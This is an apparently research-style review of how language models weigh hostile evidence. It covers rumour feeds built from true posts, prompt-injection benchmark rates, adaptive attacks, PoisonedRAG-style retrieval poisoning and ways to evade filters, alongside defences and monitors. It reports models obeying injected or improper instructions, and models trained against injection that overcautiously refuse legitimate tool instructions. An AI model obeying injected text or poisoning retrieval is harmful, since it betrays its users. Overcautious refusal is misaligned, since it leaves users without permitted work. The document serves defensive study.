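Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 16 to 1, then receives a report that favours the wrong answer with a likelihood ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule, the odds for the right answer fall to 4 to 1. If the model instead raises its prior odds to the power w, and w is 0.5, those odds shrink to 4 to 1 before it counts the report, and the report then makes them even. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1, which carries no information, would still take the model from 16 to 1 down to 4 to 1.

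The same formula implies that an adversary who can choose when to speak gains an advantage by speaking last, because each new message shrinks the effect of everything before it. Two conflicting reports from equally good sources should cancel, but if w is 0.5 and each report has a ratio of 4, a model that started undecided ends up favouring the later one by 2 to 1. Kawada and Kellis found order effects of the kind their formula predicts.

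Models were also most easily persuaded of the mistakes they already tended to make. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's unaided answers to find its most common wrong answer to a problem, then compared how often the model adopted that answer and similar wrong answers when an outside source presented them. One 31-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted theirs 99% of the time and the others about 65% of the time.

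Some of this is reasonable, because a Bayesian also accepts a claim more readily if it already seemed likely. But a Bayesian would also consider which errors the source tends to make. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers. Its report of a particular number then has a likelihood ratio of 4,000, because a mistaken source would very rarely name that number. If half of its errors are instead the same wrong number, a report of that number has a ratio of only 8. Away from the ceiling, the models gave their own most common error more credit than its initial probability explained.

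The same wrong answer could help a weak solver and harm a strong one. Where models almost never solved a problem unaided, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 16%. Where they always solved it, seeing a near miss lowered their success rate to 41%. Five models had levels of competence at which even *correct* outside answers lowered accuracy, so at those levels no source of this kind could have helped, however reliable. An agent that used the evidence properly would not, on average, lose accuracy from seeing it.

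### Cues that anyone can write

Models also respond to how a message describes its origin. In all nine models tested on arithmetic, a wrong answer was more persuasive when presented as a tool's output than as a user's claim. The odds that a model adopted the answer were about 3 to 107 times as high with the tool label, depending on the model. Models also gave less weight to their own opinion when they saw the tool result, and the smaller Gemma model gave its own opinion no weight.

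Models adopted an answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe", by a median of 18 percentage points. The name of the tool hardly mattered. Kawada and Kellis point out that these cues are only text. If an adversary can write the same words as an honest source, a model that judges origin by those words must trust both equally.

Results on expertise are less consistent. The professor was far more persuasive than the dog, but Guo and colleagues note that earlier findings conflict. Mammen and colleagues found that expertise made misleading endorsements more effective, while Wang and colleagues found that it made little difference.

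### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A language model may adopt a suggested answer even though it rejects the same answer when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that require assigning "true" or "false" to each variable so that every condition holds. They asked each model to check some invalid assignments, then separately asked it to solve the puzzle after seeing the same assignments as outside suggestions. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the assignments they had rejected. On some science problems, the rate was as high as 99.4%.

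In arithmetic, some models used an easy check. A wrong product often has the wrong last digit, which a model can detect without redoing the calculation. The evidence for this was strongest in the two Gemma models and one of the Qwen models. In the theory, anything an agent knows affects its posterior. These models could state the relevant facts when asked, though, and those facts often had no effect on their answers.

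### True posts and false rumours

The sources discussed so far made false claims, but an adversary can also mislead with true ones. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter conversations about six events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, they had a language model select true material about the event and arrange it into a short feed that suggested the rumour without asserting it.

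Each of the 14 models first read the feed without being shown the rumour and reported its conclusion and confidence. It then reported whether the feed supported the rumour. The researchers repeated this five times for each rumour and model.

Twelve models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest acceptance rate, at 91.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 42.4%. In 56 of the 84 model-event pairs, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs.

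One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. A feed of posts about the attack placed him near its start and later reported his death. A model concluded that he had died first, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In another case, a feed about the Sydney siege mentioned 13 people, and a model took this to be the number of hostages.

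The feeds changed what models said. In a separate test on 158 of the rumours, three models called 6%, 6% and 20% of them true without a feed, and 57%, 60% and 89% with one. Acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours was 27% with a feed made with a single prompt, compared with 77% for the full procedure. Asking two models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept the rumours.

The headline figure warrants some caution. The second question asked whether the feed supported the rumour, and a "yes" could reasonably mean only that the posts made the rumour more likely. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false. Most of the models were small or already old by 2026, and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the fewest rumours. That is only one model, but the results may not apply to newer ones.

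Nobody told the models that someone had selected the posts, so they took them at face value. A Bayesian would have considered how likely an ordinary feed was to contain so many posts supporting the same conclusion.

### Votes and judges

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching these mistakes. One was a majority vote, which accepted a rumour only if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it. The vote still accepted 60% to 75% of rumours, depending on the model family.

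Voting helps when voters make different mistakes. If each of the five runs had an independent 70% chance of accepting each rumour, a majority would accept 84% of them. In fact, majorities accepted rumours at close to the rates for single runs, which suggests that a model's runs tended to accept the same rumours. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement added little evidence about the event.

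The other method gave a judge model the original feed and all five reports, including their reasoning. The judge accepted 58% to 70% of the rumours. It could have detected from the feed that a crucial step was unsupported, but the reports also gave it five explanations of why the step seemed to follow.

### Does a strong reaction show that a feed is misleading?

The researchers then looked for the most influential posts in 223 misleading feeds, using six models whose answer probabilities they could read directly. For each feed, they found the post that most raised the model's belief in the rumour when shown alone. Removing that post from the full feed lowered the odds of the rumour about 15 times as much, on average, as removing a random one, though the effect ranged from almost nothing in one model to a factor of over 2,000 in another. Removing it reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of feeds,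 compared with 4.8% for a random post.

Adding these influential posts to ordinary feeds about the same events had no consistent effect. How persuasive the posts were depended on the rest of the feed, so a filter that examined each one separately could easily miss them.

The effects of individual posts also varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary reporting, which might have been a useful warning sign. To test this, Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds from known facts, such as the order of events. A program could then check whether a set of posts established a claim.

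The warning sign failed this test. It separated misleading narratives from short, plain fragments almost perfectly, but narratives made from randomly chosen evidence produced about as much variation as the misleading ones. So did valid narratives, which proved their claim. A threshold that flagged only 10% of the short fragments flagged 81% to 100% of the valid narratives. Good evidence also moves a model strongly, so the size of its reaction doesn't show whether the reaction is justified.

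### A monitor that looks for direct support

Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that examines how each post relates to the claim. A language model labels every post as establishing the claim, merely suggesting it, counting against it or being irrelevant. If a feed of n posts contains g that establish the claim, a that suggest it and u that count against it, the monitor calculates

(g + a − u) / (n/2, rounded up),

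and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. In a feed of seven posts, two suggestive posts are enough if none counts against the claim.

For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers might suggest that an airport has closed, but they don't establish it the way a post quoting an official closure notice would.

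The monitor raised an alarm for 144 of 158 misleading feeds, but for only 7 of 158 feeds of randomly chosen posts from the same events. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the feed being misleading. If one feed in a hundred were misleading, an alarm would raise the probability that a feed is misleading from 1% to 17%, so about five alarms in six would be false.

The monitor has more trouble with true claims. The researchers made 80 feeds that promoted true claims in the same way, and the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 39% of them. It checks each post separately, so it can't detect when several posts together establish a claim.

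To test whether the monitor helped, the researchers warned four models whenever it raised an alarm and let them answer "uncertain". They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the feeds used real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers generated new feeds with fictional names.

These gains look less impressive beside the 66% that a model would have scored by never accepting a claim, since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% on the feeds with fictional names, and each did worse on the feeds with real names. The test also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the new "uncertain" option, which models were told in the warning to use if a claim had only indirect support.

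### Do stated probabilities measure belief?

A language model's confidence in its reading of a feed is a poor indicator of whether someone has misled it. In the rumour study, GPT-4.1's average confidence in its initial conclusions ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 depending on the event, while Claude 3 Haiku's ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, yet both models accepted most of the rumours.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, point to a more basic problem. Two beliefs can have the same probability but rest on different amounts of evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability

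(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5, so a single stated probability, and its score under a proper scoring rule, would be the same in both cases. But one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

Li and colleagues measured how firmly nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, held their beliefs about a coin. They gave a model some evidence, then new tosses, and compared how much its answer depended on each. For example, after 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer's answer depends four times as much on the old proportion of heads as on the new one, so the old belief is worth 4 × 16 = 64 tosses.

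The strength of the models' beliefs rarely matched the evidence. When the models saw 64 tosses written out, their beliefs were as strong as 20 to 53 tosses would justify. When they saw only the totals, which carry the same evidence, their beliefs were as strong as 9 to 151 tosses would justify. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had the effect that a few dozen tosses should have, whether it claimed to cover 8 or 64. Someone who wants to plant a false belief in such a model may therefore gain little by claiming to have more data.

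A model's estimate of how often a coin lands heads also depends on how researchers measure it. They can ask the model to estimate the proportion of heads, or they can read the probability it gives to "heads" as the next word in a sequence. An ideal observer would give the same number both ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the next-word probability, but a statement of the coin's rate of heads hardly affected it. When asked for an estimate, the three smallest models followed a stated rate much more closely than they followed the record.

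The question a language model is asked can affect whether it abandons a source once the facts contradict it. In one version of an experiment by Li and colleagues, a source stated a coin's rate of heads, and the prompt said that the source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal observer would discount the report according to that record and drop it if the tosses contradicted it. When asked one question, however, a model stayed with the stated rate regardless of new evidence. With another question that had the same correct answer, the stated rate carried as much weight as 54 tosses.

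The problem with the 64 tosses largely went away when the model wrote out the counts before answering. Its belief then shifted as much as 58 to 67 tosses would justify, whether it had seen the full record or only the totals. The model also followed its written count when that count was wrong.

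## What changes when hostile text can also give instructions?

When hostile text can also give instructions, an agent can do worse than if it ignored the evidence, even if it knows that the evidence is hostile. The guarantee against this assumed that the agent chooses its own rule for responding to messages, and that it could choose to state its prior whatever message it receives. But a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, so words on the page may change which rule the model follows.

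Suppose the agent in the running example knows that a page is hostile and intends to ignore it. With probability π, instructions hidden in the page take over, and the agent states the wrong answer with complete certainty. Its expected Brier loss is

0.25(1 − π) + π = 0.25 + 0.75π,

which is worse than the prior's 0.25 for any π above zero. The agent can still guarantee 0.25 by leaving the page unopened, but it has to decide that before it knows what the page contains.

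Refusing to open pages also means losing the honest ones. Suppose an honest page carries one report that is right 80% of the time, and the agent ignores a hostile page whenever the injection fails. Opening pages then pays only if the share of hostile ones is below

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.75π).

The limit is 23% of pages if injections succeed 40% of the time, and 86% if they succeed 2% of the time. These limits assume that the worst outcome is a wrong belief, which carries a loss of at most 1 under the Brier rule. An agent that can send email or spend money can lose much more. If obeying an injection causes a loss of 100 instead of 1, the 86% limit falls to about 4%.

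### Changing the reader

The sorcerers in *Circular belief updating* could change either what people experience or how they process it. One commenter adds that a sorcerer could change people's goals and leave them perfect reasoners. A prompt injection may do the same to an agent. An agent that sends a private file to a stranger may have accurate beliefs about who wrote the page and what the file contains, in which case a scoring rule applied to its beliefs would show no damage.

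According to another comment, even an epiphany caused by a sorcerer can count as ordinary evidence, as long as the person treats it as one more experience to explain. The same applies to an instruction on a web page. If 1 in 1,000 honest pages and 1 in 5 hostile ones contain commands addressed to software, finding such a command multiplies the odds that the page is hostile by 200. The ordinary theory still applies to a reader that updates this way. Problems arise when the reader carries out the command instead of asking why it is there.

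### When actions don't follow beliefs

Language models sometimes act against their own beliefs even when nobody is attacking them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and the value it placed on each situation from the moves it tended to make. They define the belief–action gap as

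the expected value of the best move under the model's belief − the expected value of the move it made.

Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The decoded beliefs became more uncertain after reasoning, so better knowledge of the model's position doesn't explain the improvement. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

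The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because some of the measured gap may be error in the estimated values. Those values predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%.

When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Editing its internal activations during reasoning had much less effect. The experiment is only an analogy for injection, because the transplanted text was the model's own reasoning and not a stranger's web page. But it shows that text in a model's input can redirect an action. It also suggests that asking a model whether it trusts a page is a poor test of whether it will follow the page's instructions.

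### How often do models obey?

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. In a November 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%, and 100 raised it to 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed. The observed 63% suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

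Newer models do much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a later benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and others. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that people devised across 28 scenarios and that worked on several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

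OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, on a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. This is about four times Opus 5's rate in Anthropic's test, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the tests differ in difficulty or in how the developers ran them.

OpenAI also tested whether models would obey messages that appeared to come from other agents. It gave each model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board full of improper requests. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

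Even a very low success rate may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which agent obeys. If 10,000 agents read a public page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying its instructions, about 20 will obey.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows only that it stops those attacks. An adversary that has studied the defence can send anything it can write, so its best attack is at least as damaging as any on the list. The worst-case rules in the earlier sections allowed for this by considering every message the adversary could send. Nobody can check every possible message to a language model, so researchers have to search for attacks instead.

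*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model) with attacks adapted to them. The attacks got past all twelve, as Dongol (2026) reports in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. One of the defences was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it.

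Anthropic cites the same work as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks. Its system card includes tests with attackers who refine their attacks. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts | Web browsing, 10 attempts |
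|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.7%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0%, 23 of 40 | 7.1%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |

On coding tasks, fewer than 1 in 150 attempts to attack Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Robustness in one setting also may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 resisted attacks on coding tasks about as well as Opus 5 did, but followed the instructions in almost a third of those on web pages.

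Anthropic says these conditions favour the attacker, because real attackers seldom know the system and risk detection with each attempt. But the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. An attacker tuned to Opus 5 might do better, and Anthropic's public bounty for breaking the model had not yet produced results.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. These safeguards scan incoming text for injected instructions and separately block dangerous actions. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

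OpenAI tested Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this result is weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

### Why a model can't refuse every instruction

Refusing all instructions in retrieved text would stop injections, but it would also stop the model from doing much of its work. To finish a task, the model may need to follow a website's instruction to enter a code just sent to the user's inbox, or take the next step given in an error message.

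In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models that developers had trained to resist injection. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password and told it to finish without further help. The original model used its tools to find the verification code and completed the task, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. The researchers suggest that training often penalizes a model for following instructions in tool results and seldom rewards it for following legitimate ones, so the model learns to distrust them all.

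Attacks can succeed less often because an agent has become overcautious, so Dhouib and colleagues also measure how many tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. They try to train a model to behave as if the injected words weren't there, while still using the rest of the text.

First, a frozen copy of the model writes small simulated tasks, including many where success depends on guidance in a tool result. The same copy solves them, and a program checks the solutions. It then writes injections for some of the tool results, without seeing the user's request. Finally, a second copy trains on these records, with and without the injections. At each step i it minimises

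D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ),

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution over the next word (or fragment of a word) when there was no injection, pᵢ is the second copy's distribution on the text it was given, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ that is zero only when they match. The target qᵢ is the same whether or not the text contains an injection. If the training succeeded perfectly, adding the injection would change nothing about the model's behaviour, which is what a likelihood ratio of 1 does to a belief.

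The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model, on two benchmarks. AgentDyn includes more tasks in which the outside text also contains instructions the agent needs.

| | AgentDojo: tasks done without attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacks obeyed | AgentDyn: tasks done without attack | Tasks done under attack | Attacks obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
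| PromptGuard 2 (a filter) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ (earlier training method) | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

The filter more than halved the attack rate on AgentDojo, but the agent also finished far fewer tasks when under attack. SecAlign++ stopped almost every attack but lost a quarter of the ordinary tasks on AgentDyn. RAISED was about as secure and kept nearly all of those tasks. It also lowered attack rates on a Nemotron model and on Qwen3.8-27B, whose attack rate on AgentDojo was only 5.8% to begin with.

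All these attacks came from fixed sets that nobody had adapted to RAISED, so Nasr and colleagues' result is a reason to expect RAISED to do worse against a determined attacker. The method also preserves the original model's mistakes, because it trains on that model's answers.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach assumes that the model may follow instructions in a page and limits the effects. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that plans its sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so a page can supply the contents of a step but can't add one. Rules enforced outside the model then restrict what each step may do with untrusted data.

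Dongol gives machine-checked definitions of what designs like this protect. In his model, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor allows or blocks every tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up her account number and then summarise an email. If the monitor withdraws web access as soon as the agent opens the email, an instruction injected into the email to send the number over the web will fail. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence.

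Leaks are harder to define when hostile text can also give instructions. The traditional requirement is that nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's secrets, which would rule out an assistant that sends its user's free times to people who request a meeting. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A pair of possible secrets leaks if the attacker can send the same messages in both cases and observe different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for every pair it leaks, the reference agent would also leak that pair for some message the attacker could have sent.

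By this definition, an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar isn't a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine meeting request. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code, an injection that extracts it is a leak, because no genuine request would have made the assistant send the code.

Dongol's main theorem is that a fence makes every plan relatively secure if it permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted reading. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. A computer has checked the proofs, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

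Taking tools away from an agent when it reads untrusted text can block legitimate work. An agent that loses its email tool when it opens a message can't reply to that message. The monitor could let it reply with the user's approval, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, an injected instruction can cause the agent to send something else under that approval. If the user approves the exact words of the reply, the attacker can send only those words, although an attacker who times the replies may still learn whether a secret matches them.

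Relative security limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly the attacker can do so. Suppose an agent's ordinary task is to say whether a guess at a four-digit code is correct. For any two codes, some guess would tell them apart, so the agent still counts as relatively secure even if an injection makes it reveal the whole code at once. Dongol rules this out with a stricter definition, which requires that the reference agent's inputs not depend on the secret.

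The proofs don't cover an injection that makes an agent delete files or buy something without revealing a secret. They also don't cover agents that choose each step as they go, because such agents have no fixed plan to compare with. The password task would fit a fixed plan only if the planner had foreseen the verification code. The assumptions can also fail if the agent's stored memory carries untrusted text from one session to the next.

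Even a perfectly enforced plan can go wrong if it relies on false information. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier if a tracking page lists the goods as delivered. If the page is as reliable as the source in the running example and an adversary forges one report in ten, a "delivered" status is right 72% of the time. The other 28% of the time, the agent pays for goods that haven't arrived, even though it has followed the user's instructions. To be at least 95% sure, the agent would need four agreeing reports, with any tampering independent between them, and the planner would have to ask for them in advance.

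Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. A second, isolated model reads the page and answers specific questions about it. As Dongol points out, an injection can then only corrupt an answer. The planner is left with the earlier problem of a source that may lie, and it can give that source's answers whatever weight they deserve, including none. But the isolated model can still be wrong without any injection. The feeds of true posts that led most models to accept false rumours contained no commands for a monitor to block.

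## Which defences put these ideas into practice, and what do they guarantee?

Most practical defences against false content limit how much any one document, source or channel can change an answer. Their guarantees assume that the attacker wrote only a minority of what the model reads, or that the system already knows which channels to distrust. An agent that commits to its plan before reading anything still needs such a defence.

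Many of these defences protect retrieval-augmented generation systems. A program called a retriever searches a large collection for the documents most relevant to a question, and a language model uses the top few to answer it. The retriever represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker can poison the collection by adding documents that support a wrong answer.

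### Letting each document vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers, most simply by a vote. A false document can therefore spoil only the answer based on it.

Suppose the retriever finds ten documents. Seven support the right answer, and the model abstains on the other three because they don't address the question. If an attacker replaces three of the seven, the right answer still wins 4 votes to 3. If the attacker replaces a fourth, it loses 4 to 3. Each replacement can take a vote from the right answer and give one to the wrong answer, so the right answer is safe as long as the number of replacements is less than half its original lead. If the other three documents had all supported the same wrong answer, the lead would have been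 only four, and the right answer would have been safe against only one replacement.

This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, because each document gets one vote, however persuasive it is. Clipping protects an agent similarly, by limiting how far one message can move the odds.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that RobustRAG impractically assumes that each relevant document is enough to answer the question by itself and that the retriever will find many such documents. RobustRAG is also slow because it has to run the model once per document.

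Tests by Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, support the first objection. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, RobustRAG answered 55% to 57% of questions correctly when there was no attack, compared with 71% to 76% for the same models without a defence. When one document in ten was poisoned, the models gave the attacker's answer to 19% to 40% of HotpotQA questions, but to only 3% to 18% on two other sets of questions. This is probably because the right answer gets few votes when no single document contains it, so one false vote can win. (Quan and colleagues were promoting a rival defence.)

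### Looking for agreement

Two defences from 2026 avoid running the model on each document by comparing the documents' embeddings instead.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by joining its three embeddings, then finds the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. The model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings. The idea is that if most groups contain no poisoned document, the centre should be close to the content of the honest documents.

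The guarantee holds only if most groups contain no poisoned documents. One poisoned document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee no longer applies. By comparison, a vote among eight documents that all supported the right answer would survive three replacements. Tan and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 20% for their main tests, which would be 1.6 documents in eight, so the guarantee covers those tests only if they rounded down to one.

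The guarantee also limits only the angle by which poisoning can turn the selected embedding, and it doesn't cover the answer. In tests under attack, the average limit ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, the attack and the questions. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity, so these limits rule out very little. The measured attack rates are better evidence that the method works.

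RAGSentinel, the defence by Quan and colleagues, uses a separate model to measure how each document changes the embedding of the question. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic, and treats what remains as a sign of what the document claims. It then finds the geometric median of these changes, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of documents can't move this point far. The answering model receives only the documents that agree best with this point and with their neighbours, at most five out of ten.

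Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every poisoned document if three conditions hold:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The honest documents change the embedding in roughly the same way.
- Every poisoned document changes it in a sufficiently different way from every honest one.

The difference that is sufficient depends partly on how far the attacker can move the centre. The proof limits this distance to at most k/(k − 2k′) times the largest distance between two honest documents, where k is the number of documents and k′ is the number poisoned. With ten documents, the factor is 1.25 if one is poisoned and 5 if four are.

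The defender can't check the third condition without knowing which documents are poisoned. Quan and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the separate model, but their default choice is freely available. When they tested attackers who knew the method but not the model's output, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 8% to as much as 11%.

The table shows results for one model, Mistral-7B, under the PoisonedRAG attack described below. Attack success is the share of questions where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The two teams' baselines differ, so each defence should be compared with the results from the same team.

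| | Natural Questions: accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan: no defence | 71% | 53% | 40% | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| Quan: RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% | 57% | 57% | 30% |
| Quan: RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% | 68% | 63% | 9% |
| Tan: no defence | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
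| Tan: RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Tan: PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model is right. With PRA-RAG, the attack on HotpotQA succeeded only 3% of the time, but accuracy was 37%. That would satisfy an adversary who wants the model to give any wrong answer, not a particular one. In Tan and colleagues' tests, more attacks succeeded against RobustRAG, but it gave more right answers.

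Quan and colleagues used 100 questions from each set, so differences of a few points mean little. How much RAGSentinel lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was 7 to 15 points.

### The attacker decides how many documents to write

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of poisoned documents retrieved, but the attacker has a lot of control over that number. The theory of tampering assumed a fixed rate, such as one message in ten, but an attacker who writes web pages can aim them at one question and make them much more common among the results for that question than in the whole collection.

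Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack called PoisonedRAG. A poisoned document has to be retrieved and then lead the model to the wrong answer. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, the simplest way to get a document retrieved is to put the question itself in the text. An attacker who knows how the retriever works can also search for words that bring the document's embedding closer to the question's.

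The Natural Questions collection that Pathmanathan and colleagues used contains about 2.7 million documents. Six poisoned pages would be about 0.0002% of it, but if all six ranked among the top ten for one question, they would be 60% of the pages given to the model. That share is above the blinding threshold for the source in the running example, and it violates the majority condition that both newer defences need.

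RAGSentinel's results got worse as the number of poisoned documents approached this limit. With up to two in ten poisoned, fewer than 14% of attacks succeeded. With about four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

Retrieving more documents helps if the attacker has written only one. When Quan and colleagues raised the number retrieved from 8 to 16, attack success on Natural Questions fell from 5% to 1%. But the attacker can respond by writing more pages, while the number of honest pages that answer the question stays the same. Tan and colleagues argue that large-scale poisoning is too expensive, which is plausible for a popular topic. But if only two honest pages discuss a small company, an attacker needs just three false ones for a majority.

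### Stopping poisoned documents from being retrieved

Another approach is to keep poisoned documents out of the results. One early method measured each document's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on several attacks. Ordinary Natural Questions documents had an average perplexity of 143. Documents padded with words chosen by a search procedure reached 989 with one retriever and over 12,000 with another, so a filter could catch them. But documents that simply contained the question scored 119, and those rewritten by a language model trained for the attack scored 74, so both looked less suspicious than ordinary documents. Paraphrasing the documents before retrieval also failed against these more readable attacks.

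Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences. RAGMask hides a few words of a document at a time and checks how similar the rest is to the question. If hiding some words lowers the similarity sharply, RAGMask deletes them and ranks the document again. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments. It retrieves documents using each combination, then keeps those retrieved most often.

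Suppose RAGPart cuts a document into five fragments, two of them poisoned, and averages three at a time. Nine of the ten combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. RAGPart's proof assumes that averaging makes a single poisoned fragment harmless, which would leave seven of the ten combinations safe.

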